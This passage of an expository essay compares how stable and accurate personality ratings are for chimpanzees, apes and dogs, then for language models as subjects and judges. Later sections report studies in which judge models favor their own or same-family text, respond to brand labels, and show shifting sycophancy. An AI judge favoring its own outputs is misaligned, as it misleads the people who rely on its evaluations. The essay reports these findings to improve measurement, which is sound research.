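With *S* = 4, *O* = 4 and *N* = 2, the first keeper's ratings correlate with the same keeper's later ratings at .80 and with a new keeper's at .40, which is also a typical single-rater ICC for animals. Half of the stable variance in the first keeper's ratings comes from the keeper's opinion.

Ratings can be noticeably noisy even over a few days. One field assistant in the Gombe study accidentally rated the same chimpanzee twice, three days apart, and Weiss and colleagues report that the two sets of 24 ratings correlated .66. The chimpanzee's personality is unlikely to have changed much in that time, so the differences are probably mostly noise, although this is a single case.

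The strongest design would use new raters who have seen only the animal's later behavior and know nothing of its reputation, because they would not share the first raters' private opinions. A high correlation between the two groups' ratings would be good evidence of a lasting trait, but a low one would be ambiguous, since the animals may have changed or the two groups may see them differently.

### Three averages that are hard to compare

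Freeman and Gosling's 2010 review found a mean retest reliability of .58 in eight studies of nonhuman primates. *Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) found an average correlation of .43 in 31 studies. *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) found a mean repeatability of .37 across 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species, from crickets to elephant seals.

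Bell and colleagues used *repeatability*, an intraclass correlation that counts all variation within an individual over time as inconsistency. In the example of the four chimpanzees, the ordinary correlation is 1.00 but repeatability is .25, because every animal's score changed. Comparing repeatability with ordinary correlations therefore can't show that primates have the most stable personalities.

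Bell and colleagues included only measured behavior and left out zoo and domesticated animals, so their average repeatability covers neither keepers' ratings nor dogs. Nearly two thirds of their estimates concern courtship, such as the calls of male frogs, or mate preference. Mate preference was among the least repeatable behaviors, and aggression was among the most.

The comparison between dogs and other animals also depends on how the correlations are averaged. The .43 for dogs comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs between studies and gives small studies relatively more weight. Under a fixed-effect model, the kind that Bell and colleagues used, the average for dogs falls to .29, which is below the .37 for other animals.

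In the dog studies, the interval between tests ranged from three days to more than four years, with an average of 21 weeks. Correlations for adult dogs fell from .60 when the interval was under 10 weeks to .32 when it was over 24 weeks. Repeating the same test gave a correlation of .49, compared with .27 for a different test of the same trait. The average correlation was .51 for dogs first tested as adults and .30 for those first tested as puppies. Puppies' aggression was fairly stable (.51), but their responsiveness to training, which many buyers care about, was not (.16).

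Trait ratings and behavior codings were equally stable in dogs, at .42 each. If raters were mainly repeating old opinions, ratings would probably be more stable than codings. However, most of the raters did not own or care for the dogs. Many may have been scoring what a dog did in a test, which would have given them little chance to form the settled opinion a keeper has after ten years.

### Great apes tested twice in 50 days

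Researchers can avoid the problem of settled opinions by recording what animals do. Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008), in *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, studied 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. They recorded 76 behaviors in 14 tests and two group situations, then repeated the whole series after a break of about two weeks. Four of the apes took part only in the group observations. To measure persistence, the researchers timed how long an ape kept pressing buttons on a box that had earlier given it food but no longer worked. In another test, the experimenter put on a rubber mask of an elderly man and offered grapes, and apes that took longer to accept the first grape scored higher on anxiety.

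The mean retest correlation was .78 for single behaviors and .77 for the 19 traits that the researchers built from them. The lowest trait correlations were .25 for sexual activity and .29 for impulsiveness, and the highest was .97 for friendliness to youngsters. The mean for the profiles of individual apes was .76 after the researchers removed the average profile of all the apes. That average profile correlated .97 between the two periods, so leaving it in would have made almost any ape look stable.

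Several features of the design favored high values. The interval was short, and the same experimenter ran every test with the same equipment. The researchers also averaged repeated sessions within each period, which reduces chance variation. Any differences between the four species also counted as differences between subjects.

The apes were much less consistent from one situation to another. Their aggressiveness scores in four situations, including a keeper's visit and the masked stranger, correlated only .25 on average. Some apes reacted more aggressively to keepers than to the masked stranger, and others did the opposite. But these patterns were stable, with a mean retest correlation of .77. A keeper who rates an ape as aggressive year after year could therefore be right about how it treats keepers without knowing how it treats strangers.

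### Chimpanzees rated again after 10 and 37 years

In *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees*, Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues (2020) compared two sets of staff ratings of 50 captive chimpanzees in Texas, made about ten years apart on the same 40 items. The items formed six dimensions, including "methodical" (being goal-oriented and looking after oneself) and "reactivity" (being impulsive, jealous and temperamental).

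| Dimension | Average level after ten years | Rank-order stability, ICC(3,*k*) | Chimpanzees with a reliable change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Higher | .85 | 18% |
| Extraversion | No significant change | .71 | 2% |
| Reactivity | Lower | .66 | 58% |
| Openness | No significant change | .60 | 18% |
| Agreeableness | Lower | .54 | 12% |
| Methodical | No significant change | .49 | 6% |

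As in the example of the four chimpanzees, average dominance rose while the chimpanzees' order stayed largely the same. The last column uses the *reliable change index*, which divides an individual's change in score by the standard error expected from measurement error alone. About 5 percent of chimpanzees would pass the threshold by chance if none had changed. The 58 percent for reactivity is far above that, and many of these animals had been juveniles or adolescents at the first rating.

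The ICCs in the table look higher than ordinary retest correlations would. If *k* refers to the two rating periods, the ICCs measure the reliability of ratings averaged over both. In that case, the Spearman-Brown formula converts the range of .49 to .85 into about .33 to .75 for a single retest.

Disagreement between raters also limits how high a retest correlation can go. The expected maximum is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the trait methodical, the reliabilities of the raters' averages were .36 and .41, so the limit is about .38, close to the converted retest value of .33. The chimpanzees' order on this trait may therefore have changed very little, even though it has the lowest figure in the table. For agreeableness, the limit is about .61 and the converted value is .37. This larger gap is better evidence that some animals changed. These limits are approximate,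 because a few raters took part both times and their private opinions could have raised the correlations.

Rawlings and colleagues also compared 14 chimpanzees who had the same raters both times with 36 whose raters had changed. Stability was higher with the same raters on four of the six dimensions, as expected if raters carry their opinions over from the first rating. With new raters, the ICCs ranged from .03 to .82, so new raters can closely reproduce an old ranking but sometimes do not reproduce it at all.

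The longest interval between ratings is about 37 years, for 24 wild chimpanzees at Gombe. Seven researchers rated them in July and August 1973 by choosing which emotion in each of a set of pairs better described each animal. Field assistants later rated the same chimpanzees for Weiss and colleagues on a different questionnaire. The earlier ratings gave eight dimensions and the later ones six, which makes 48 correlations. Nine were statistically significant and larger than .4 in absolute value. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results among 48 independent tests.

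Six of the nine correlations fit what researchers know about human traits, and two more fit the way the later questionnaire defined its items. For example, chimpanzees that the first group of raters had called gregarious scored higher on extraversion, and those it had called timid scored lower on dominance. But conscientiousness was not significantly related to anything in the 1973 ratings, and being distrustful was not significantly related to being disagreeable. Because the questionnaires differed, a missing correlation may mean that the traits changed or that the two dimensions never measured the same thing.

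The raters differed in training, nationality and language, so this is a much stronger test than asking one keeper twice. However, the two sets of ratings, though made 37 years apart, may partly describe behavior from the same period. Many of the chimpanzees had died long before 2010, and the assistants rated them from memory. The first assistants started work in 1969, so some may have been remembering the animals as they were when the researchers watched them. To that extent, the result shows that observers agreed and that their memories lasted, more than it shows that a chimpanzee's personality stayed the same for decades.

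### Repeating the same prompt to a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each word partly by chance, using probabilities that depend on its weights and the text so far. Researchers measure how much the answers vary by repeating the same test, which they can do thousands of times in an afternoon.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and completed an eating-disorder symptom questionnaire in 50 separate runs per case. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 2 to 4 percent for five models and 7.7 percent for the sixth. For 30 percent of item-condition combinations, the score was the same in all 50 runs. Symptoms are not personality traits, but the procedure is the same as for a trait questionnaire.

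Stability between runs of the same model is weak evidence for a trait, because the model's weights stay fixed, whereas a chimpanzee has new experiences and ages between ratings. The researcher can also make the answers more uniform by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At the lowest temperature, a model may give the same answer every time, even to a question it has no sensible basis for answering. When the prompt describes a patient, some of the stability comes from the researcher supplying the same description 50 times.

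A small coefficient of variation also does not measure differences between models, since two models with the same average can both have small coefficients. Fifty runs of six models still provide only six models to compare.

Ratings can be stable without being accurate. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, the simulated patients consistently scored higher than the published scores of the cases they were imitating.

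Some studies have found much less stability. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) reports limited stability over time in its title, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied widely over repeated measurements and were less stable than human scores. These results may differ from those for the simulated patients because the models, settings and prompts differed, and the patients' detailed descriptions left less room for variation.

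### Changing the words or their order

A person who agrees with "I am talkative" should also agree with "I talk a lot", whichever comes first. If a model's score changes with the wording, the score partly measures the questionnaire rather than the model. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* presented the same items in three forms and found that models differed markedly from people in how well their answers kept to the items' core meaning.

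*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests of language models, describes how Jen-tse Huang and colleagues made 2,500 versions of a test by varying the instructions, items, language, answer labels and order. A study that repeats only one of those versions 50 times can produce a very precise average that another version would not reproduce.

Researchers can treat wordings much as they treat raters, by giving several models the same ten wordings and calculating an ICC. A wording that raises every model's score by half a point doesn't change the ranking, just as a keeper who rates every animal equally leniently doesn't. A wording that raises one model's score and lowers another's is more damaging, because the ranking then depends on which wording the researcher chose.

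The wording of a persona can also affect how much ratings change during a conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with high, moderate or low intensity of the characteristic under study, and the researchers described the characters in plain text, in a paraphrase or by scores on a scale. For high-intensity characters, observers' ratings fell over the conversation by 4.0 points with plain text, 3.7 with the paraphrase and 2.7 with the scale.

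### New conversations and long ones

The same experiment in *Stable Personas* gives a reason to distrust stable self-reports. Between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, the self-reports of high-intensity characters changed by only 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings of those characters fell. The character description in the prompt may be enough for the model to keep giving the same questionnaire answers even when its conversation no longer fits them, much as a keeper might repeat an old opinion of an animal.

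Self-reports can change during a conversation. When the simulated patients had a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, symptom scores rose in four of five models. A profile measured in a model's first reply may therefore differ from one measured after a long conversation.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in four tasks, either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The questions were specific to each task and did not measure the Big Five. Across 54 variations of settings and prompts, the average correlation between answers in the same and separate conversations was .81 for honesty, .59 for sycophancy (giving in to what others say), .52 for implicit bias and .23 for risk-taking in a card game. These correlations measure how well the variations kept the same order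 within each model, so they do not show whether one model stays more honest than another.

The researchers also gave the models 30 personas, which raised the consistency of self-reports by .14 on average. A detailed character gives a model something definite to repeat in every conversation. For behavior, the correlation between the two arrangements was .98 for implicit bias but −.02 for sycophancy, even though self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent. Some models' level of sycophancy apparently changed when they had just answered questions about it.

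*Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested whether differences between characters persist when the topic changes. Models played populations of fictional characters and real people, and each character answered a questionnaire about personal values after conversations on different topics. The study measured rank-order and profile stability. Models from the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families kept the characters' order better than those from the LLaMA-2 and Phi families, but all had lower rank-order stability than people, even though the comparison favored the models. Developers have since replaced these models, so the comparison with people may not hold for current ones.

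### New releases under the same product name

When a company updates a chatbot, users may report that it has become colder or more flattering. If the subject being rated is a set of weights and the company has replaced them, the new release is a different subject. Comparing the two releases is then more like rating a second chimpanzee with the same name than rating the first one again after ten years. If the subject is the product, it is still the same subject, and its personality may have changed.

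It is hard to guess how much ratings could change between model versions. Without a persona, the models in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* gave answers that ranged across nearly the whole symptom scale. Models with different weights can therefore answer the same questions very differently, although successive models from one company may be more alike than models from different companies.

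A change in scores after an update may also come from the hidden instructions or settings rather than the weights. A researcher with access to them could test the old and new weights with both the old and new instructions. If scores change with the instructions but not with the weights, the update changed the chatbot's role more than its underlying tendencies.

As with the four chimpanzees, every chatbot's score could change while their ranking stayed the same. To detect this, researchers need ratings of several products before and after their updates, because one product's history can show only that its own score changed.

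The raters may have changed too. People who have used chatbots for two years may expect more warmth than they did at first, and a company may have updated the judge model as well as the chatbot. Researchers can check by saving old conversations and having the new raters score them mixed with recent ones, without saying which are which. If the new raters score the old conversations lower than the first raters did, at least part of the apparent change comes from the raters. If somebody has kept the old weights, researchers can also hold new conversations with the earlier release, but they can't make new observations of the Gombe chimpanzees as they were in 1973.

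## How much of a rating comes from the rater?

Part of nearly every rating comes from the rater. Some raters score everyone generously, and many have opinions of particular subjects that nobody else shares. In research on dogs, owners mostly agree with a friend about their dog but agree weakly with strangers who watch it. Breed stereotypes explain little of the agreement with strangers. Judge models often score text higher when they or a related model wrote it, even when researchers hide who wrote it.

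### Splitting a rating into parts

The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the *social relations model* in the late 1970s. It divides a rating into the same parts as the intraclass correlation does, except that, as Kenny (2021) describes it, the rater's particular view of one subject has a term of its own. With error included, the equation is

rating = grand mean + rater effect + subject effect + rater-by-subject effect + error.

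Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate three dogs for friendliness on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Rex | Spot | Tess | Rater's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dog's average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The grand mean is 4. Ana's average and Rex's average are each one point above it, so her rater effect and his subject effect are both +1. We would expect Ana to give Rex 4 + 1 + 1, or 6, but she gives him 7. The extra point is either her particular opinion of Rex or error. We would expect Ben to give Rex 5, but he gives him 4.

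Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that researchers need to measure the same thing twice, either at two times or in two ways, to separate the rater-by-subject effect from random error. If Ana rates Rex a point higher than expected both times, the extra point probably comes from the rater-by-subject effect. This effect is a rater's lasting private opinion of a subject, and it made one keeper's two ratings agree better than the ratings of two different keepers.

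The researcher compares variances to find out how much each source matters. Subtracting the rater and dog effects from the table leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 (the squares add up to 4, with 4 degrees of freedom). The raters' averages also have a variance of 1, but a third of this comes from the remainder, because each average covers three dogs. Subtracting that third leaves .67 for the raters, and the same calculation gives .67 for the dogs. About 29 percent of the total variance comes from how generous the raters are, 29 percent from differences between the dogs that the raters agree on, and 43 percent from private opinions and error. If we ignore generosity, as the consistency ICC does, the dogs' share is .67/1.67, or .40, which is about typical for one rater in the animal studies.

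The correction matters in small groups. In Kenny's example, where six people rate one another, it lowers the variance between raters from 1.772 to 1.306. It can also produce a negative variance, which researchers usually treat as zero.

A rater-by-subject effect can reflect a real difference in how the subject behaves with different raters. Rex may be friendlier to Ana because she feeds him, just as some of the Leipzig apes were more aggressive to keepers than to a masked stranger. If Ana's extra point disappears when she, Ben and Cleo all rate Rex from the same recordings, it probably came from how Rex behaves with her.

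### When the subject cannot rate back

Kenny and La Voie designed the model for people who rate each other. In a *round robin*, everyone in a group rates everyone else, so a researcher can also test whether people who like others are generally liked, and whether Ana especially likes Ben if he especially likes her. Kenny calls the first pattern generalized reciprocity and the second dyadic reciprocity.

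Rex cannot rate Ana or himself, so the researcher cannot estimate either kind of reciprocity or compare the raters' view of Rex with his own. The researcher can still estimate the rater, subject and rater-by-subject effects if several people each rate several dogs. Kenny warns that the model does not work if each person belongs to only one pair. When every owner rates only their own dog, a high score could mean that the dog is friendly, that the owner rates generously, or that the owner is especially fond of that dog.

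Language models can rate one another, and they can rate their own text without being told that they wrote it. People cannot easily rate their own behavior this way. Researchers can use these ratings to measure whether a rater favors itself.

### Where a rater can go wrong

The social relations model measures how much raters differ, and Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model helps explain why. Its four steps are relevance, availability, detection and utilization (W. W. Norton chapter). If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed 41 percent of the time.

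*Relevance* means that the subject does something that depends on the trait. Behavior at a party is more informative than behavior on a bus, where almost everyone just sits. A zookeeper learns more about which chimpanzee is bold when a strange object appears in the enclosure than when they all eat their usual breakfast. Someone reading a model's transcripts can't learn whether it admits mistakes if it made none. Hidden instructions to be polite can also make very different models behave alike. Putting the subject under some strain may help. In research on people, observers judged neuroticism more accurately when they watched someone give a short speech on camera than when the person was in a more relaxed situation.

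The relevant behavior must also be *available* to the rater. A keeper who goes home in the evening misses what the chimpanzees do at night, and some animals may hide their quarrels when the keeper is near. Funder's human example is a boss who gets so angry at bad news that employees hide their mistakes from him. A transcript of a conversation with a model contains every word, but the reader sees only the conversations that somebody kept. If users mostly share the funny or alarming ones, the reader may get a very distorted picture of the model. The length of observation also matters, since people can judge extraversion with some accuracy after five seconds but need at least several minutes for neuroticism, openness and agreeableness.

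At the *detection* step, the rater has to notice the behavior. A keeper hosing the floor may miss a brief threat. The transcript reader can reread a passage, but may still skim a long answer and miss the sentence where the model drops an earlier claim without saying so.

Raters can also overlook the behavior they are watching. Kinship's *People Are Not Really Great at Reading Dogs' Emotions, New Study Says* describes an experiment by Holly Molinaro, Clive Wynne and colleagues in which more than 850 people judged how happy dogs in videos were. The researchers had paired some situations with a dog's reaction to a different one, such as the offer of a toy with the reaction to a vacuum cleaner. People who thought a dog was reacting to a vacuum cleaner judged it agitated, while people who saw the same reaction paired with a leash judged it joyful.

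People may still often be right about dogs. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, distinguishes an error, which is a departure from the correct answer in a laboratory task, from a mistake, which is a wrong judgment about a real individual. Outside the laboratory, the vacuum cleaner and the dog's reaction to it occur together, so guessing the reaction from the situation will often give the right answer. But relying on the situation is a serious weakness in personality ratings, because the rater will describe how dogs in general react to vacuum cleaners and miss the unusual dog that enjoys them.

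The last step, *utilization*, is drawing the right conclusion from a cue. A new keeper may take a chimpanzee's bared teeth for a smile when the animal is afraid. A model that apologizes five times in a transcript may seem anxious, as a person who did so might be, but its training may have made apology its standard reply to any complaint. Raters have had far more practice reading such cues in people than in language models.

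Accuracy may depend more on the subject than on the rater. Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz studied 380 people and found that accuracy varied much more between the people being judged (an estimate of .20) than between the judges (.04), according to the W. W. Norton chapter. People who are easy to judge behave consistently, so acquaintances from different settings describe them similarly. If the same is true of language models, training better raters will do little to improve the accuracy of judgments about a model whose behavior changes with every prompt.

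### Dogs, owners, friends and strangers

In *A Dog's Got Personality* (2003), Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John compared judgments of 78 dog owners with judgments of their dogs. Each owner rated themselves and their dog, and a peer who knew them rated both as well. The owner and peer ratings correlated .62 on average for the dogs and .55 for the owners. Owners and peers therefore agreed about the dogs at least as well as they agreed about the owners, even though the owners could draw on their own thoughts and feelings when they rated themselves.

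Owners talk to their friends about their dogs, so the researchers also had independent observers watch the dogs in a field test and rate them. The owners' ratings correlated .27 on average with the observers' ratings. In a separate study of people, the corresponding average was .22. By the formula used earlier for Mischel's coefficients, a correlation of .27 means correctly predicting which of two equally common outcomes will occur about 64 percent of the time, and .22 means 61 percent.

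The observers could see the dogs, and that creates another problem. If a Doberman's owner and a stranger both think that Dobermans are aggressive, their ratings will agree whatever this Doberman does. Gosling, Kwan and John therefore had people rate the dogs from photographs. These raters had nothing to go on except appearance, including breed, so their ratings measured the stereotype. The researchers then calculated the correlation between owners and observers with the photograph ratings held constant:

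partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)),

where 1 is the owner, 2 is the observer and 3 is the photograph rating. If the photograph ratings had correlated .50 with both of the others, a correlation of .27 would have dropped to .03. It dropped only to .26, so appearance explains very little of the agreement.

The control would not remove all of the stereotype's effect if the photograph raters disagreed with one another or did not recognize a breed that the owners and observers knew well. The observers also rated the dogs' behavior instead of counting it, so their scores are impressions too, and might reflect habits of judgment that they share with the owners and that have nothing to do with appearance.

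The .22 for people is also not a matched control for the .27 for dogs, because it came from another study with different people and different situations. The sample of 78 dogs is fairly small, and a single correlation of .27 in a sample that size has a 95 percent confidence interval of about .05 to .46. The study therefore doesn't show that dogs are easier to judge than people, though it also gives no reason to think they are harder.

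### Do people project themselves onto dogs?

An anxious owner who says that her dog is anxious may be describing herself. To test for this, researchers can correlate people's self-ratings with their ratings of other people or animals. A high correlation is called *assumed similarity* in ratings of people and usually anthropomorphism in ratings of animals, where critics treat it as a reason to distrust the ratings.

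In *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, Kwan, Gosling and John (2008) used a social relations analysis in two studies to compare how people perceive other people with how they perceive dogs. They looked at whether raters projected their views of themselves or of other people. Neither kind of projection was stronger for dogs than for humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Beastly Selves*, an account by a member of the team, goes further and suggests that projection is a greater problem in judgments of humans.

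This answers the objection that ratings of animals are especially open to projection. People also project onto each other, so it does not rule out projection onto dogs.

A correlation between an owner's personality and their dog's can also reflect a real similarity. *Birds of a feather flock together?* (Turcsán, Range and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the personalities of dogs and their owners match. According to a summary by Maddie's Fund (2012), an animal welfare foundation, the similarity on four dimensions was also significant when an independent peer, rather than the owner, rated the dog. So owners projecting their own personalities onto their dogs cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people choose dogs that suit them, or dogs and owners come to behave alike.

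Still, the peer may have known the owner. *Spontaneous Trait Transference from Dogs to Owners* (2004) found that people attribute a breed's traits to the owner, and expect a Chihuahua's owner to be more nervous and a Doberman's owner to be more aggressive. Some people seemed to believe that owners choose dogs like themselves. A peer who believes this could make owner and dog look more similar than they are. It would be safer to use one rater who has met only the dog and another who has met only the owner.

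Projection is also easier to recognize if each person rates several dogs. If they project, people who consider themselves anxious would rate all the dogs as more anxious than other raters do, so their self-ratings would correlate with their rater effects. A real match between one owner and one dog would not produce this correlation.

### Raters who know the model's name

A company's name can affect how people rate a language model, much as a breed can affect how people rate a dog. Researchers can easily remove the name from a transcript or replace it with a false one, but they can't easily hide a dog's breed from someone watching the dog.

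Suppose two models, X and Y, write one answer each, and raters score both for warmth under both names.

| | Named as X | Named as Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X's answer | 6 | 5 |
| Y's answer | 5 | 4 |

When the answers are labeled with their true names, X's answer scores two points higher than Y's. One point comes from the name, since either answer scores one point higher when labeled as X's, and the other comes from the answer itself.

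*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) used this kind of design with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as both writers and judges. The judges saw the texts with no label, the true label or a false one. The overall score for Claude's text fell from 60 percent with its true label to about 18 percent when it was labeled "Gemini". Gemini gave ChatGPT's text 60.7 percent when it was labeled "Claude", the highest single score in that condition.

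In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models judged literary style. They chose the AI-written text 49.7 percent of the time without labels, 39.6 percent when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 62.7 percent when it was labeled as human-written. Crediting it to "an award-winning AI" raised the figure only slightly, to 41.0 percent. Changing the label alone could therefore change which text most judges preferred.

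People also react to such labels. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants trusted comments more when they believed a human had written them than when they believed an AI had (an estimated difference of 0.76), and source cues affected participants' judgments of fallacies more than language models' judgments. The name therefore still needs to be hidden when people replace models as judges.

A judge model's ratings can also depend on which model it is told it is. In one test from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a model told that it was Gemini Flash gave an average score of 4.89 to a job candidate who praised Gemini and 4.79 to one who praised Claude. When the same model was told that it was Claude Sonnet, it gave them 4.81 and 4.87, reversing the preference. These differences are at most a tenth of a point, but in another test, on security software, telling the model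 that it was Claude Sonnet turned a near tie into a 0.38-point lead for the Claude-powered product.

A researcher who cannot hide a model's name from raters could copy the photograph test by having one group rate each model from its name alone. The researcher would then check how much of the informed raters' agreement remained after controlling for those ratings.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judge models, like keepers, differ in how leniently they rate overall. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated the same 12 persona profiles. They ranked the profiles in much the same order of attractiveness, but their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09. As with the panda keepers, these differences matter most when different judges rate different subjects.

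The models also differed in how widely they spread their ratings. One model's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.10 and another's had 2.41. Subtracting each judge's average does not correct for this. If one judge gives three chatbots 6, 4 and 2 and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, both judges have an average of 4 and rank the chatbots the same way. But in the social relations model, the first judge appears to have a special liking for the top chatbot and a special dislike of the bottom one. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing ranks instead of raw scores.

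Researchers can also estimate strictness with a *many-facet Rasch model*, a method from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied it to ratings of text summaries by people and by language models. For two neighboring scores, *c* and *c* + 1, the model is

log [P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = *θ* − *ρ* − *δ* − *τ*,

where *θ* is the quality of the summary, *ρ* is the severity of the rater, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and *τ* is how hard it is to move up from score *c*. If *θ* − *δ* − *τ* equals 1, a rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either.

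This equation assumes that a strict rater is equally strict with every subject. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested this assumption in ratings of hateful comments by adding terms for particular combinations, such as one rater with comments about one social group. It also found that most models became stricter when the questions came in reverse order. A rater's strictness may therefore depend partly on the questionnaire.

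### Judge models that favor their own text

Leniency can easily be mistaken for favoritism. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents built on different models wrote descriptions of how parts of a neural network work, and two judge models scored the quality of the descriptions.

| Judge | GPT-5.4's descriptions | Gemini's descriptions | Gemini's lead |
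| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | .48 | .60 | .12 |
| Gemini-3.1 | .58 | .67 | .09 |

The Gemini judge scored Gemini's descriptions higher than the GPT judge did (.67 versus .60), but the gap between the judges was slightly larger for GPT's descriptions. Gemini's lead was therefore slightly smaller with the Gemini judge, the opposite of what self-preference would produce. On a second measure, accuracy, Gemini's lead was .23 with the Gemini judge and .12 with the GPT judge, so at least one judge favored its own model relative to the other.

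With more judges, a researcher can better tell which ones are biased. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is +2. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the judges rank the same text, and leniency cancels out because each judge must assign the same eight ranks.

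The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favored their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias shrank by 0.094 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 and did not clearly change as the conversations got longer.

The judges favored their own answers even without names, so something in the text must have been enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the judges found text from their own model family easier to predict. Its average log-probability per token was 0.69 higher than that of text from other families, which makes each token about twice as probable on average. Judges gave extra support to text from their own family, but controlling for predictability cut this effect by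 61 percent, from .299 to .116, and the remaining effect was still significant. Predictable text may also share the judge's style or meet its standards for a good answer, so familiarity itself may not account for the full 61 percent.

A judge's taste may be right. If a model has learned that careful answers are better, it will tend to write careful answers and rank them highly. Its ranking will differ from the other judges' rankings, but comparing the judges cannot show which is mistaken.

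Not every judge favors models from its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), smaller Gemma models had win rates 3.80 percentage points higher with a Gemma judge than with the other judges. Smaller LLaMA models had win rates 2.63 points higher with a LLaMA judge, but smaller Qwen models had win rates 2.78 points lower with a Qwen judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

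These studies mostly concern the quality of answers, but *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examined personality traits. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 each annotated ten models' responses to 500 prompts on 40 traits. The three GPT models among the ten served as a neutral baseline because they belonged to neither judge's family. Relative to them, switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' trait strengths by .025 on average and raised the Claude models' by .016. The effect was significant on 17 of the 40 traits for the Gemini models and 13 for the Claude models, where chance would produce about two at the 5 percent level. Self-preference therefore affects trait ratings too. The average effect is small, but it may hide larger effects on a few traits.

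Huang and Hadfi's experiment had no such baseline, so self-preference, like leniency, could explain why GPT-4o's observers rated its personas as more agreeable than the personas rated themselves.

### Crossing judges, texts and names

One experiment can separate most of these effects if several judges, preferably including people, rate the same texts from several models. Each text appears without a model name, with the correct name and with a false one, and no judge sees the same text twice in a row.

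| Effect | Comparison that reveals it |
| --- | --- |
| Leniency | One judge's average for all the texts against the other judges' averages |
| Brand stereotype | The same text under different names |
| Favoring one's own name | The effect of a judge's own name on that judge against its effect on other judges |
| Favoring one's own text | A judge's unnamed text against the other judges' ratings of it, after removing leniency |

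Raters may still be able to identify a model after its name is removed, because models sometimes mention who made them and some have recognizable habits of phrasing or formatting. Researchers can delete explicit mentions and ask raters to guess which model wrote each text. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked. Rewriting the texts to remove these habits would hide the model's identity better, but it might also remove the behavior the raters are supposed to judge, such as a tendency to flatter.

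The design cannot detect a bias that all the judges share, because their agreement looks like a subject effect. For example, in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, every evaluator tended to rank applications lower when a locally hosted model had written them.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested how models behave under pressure, faced the same difficulty. A Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models. The gap was 0.39 points with a GPT-5.2 judge and 0.35 with a Gemini 3 Pro judge, so the Claude judge was not favoring its own family. All three judges might still have liked the same style of answer, so the researchers had five people rate each of 50 transcripts. The human ratings correlated .84 with the Claude judge's, which makes a bias peculiar to language models less likely, though the same polite phrases may still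 impress both people and models.

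## Do ratings only reflect which trait words mean similar things?

Similarity of meaning explains part of the pattern in trait ratings, but probably not all of it. People's ratings from memory match word meaning more closely than they match simple counts of behavior. Some of this gap may come from how researchers count behavior. In chimpanzees and orangutans, differences in how keepers use the words do not explain which traits go together, although a belief shared by all the keepers still might. Language models answer trait questionnaires in a consistent pattern, but in a study of eight models, that pattern was missing from the replies they were likely to give users.

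Raters can rely on their implicit personality theories instead of observation. *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* (Semin and Greenslade, 1985) cites a 1966 finding by Passini and Norman that people could reproduce a known set of personality dimensions when rating individuals they knew very little about.

Overlap in word meaning is mainly a problem for the broad dimensions that researchers build from ratings. If keepers rate chimpanzees on 43 adjectives and the adjectives fall into six groups, the groups may be dimensions of chimpanzee personality or just sets of related English words. The overlap is less of a problem for agreement on a single trait, because word meaning alone cannot produce that agreement.

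### Behavior, memory and meaning

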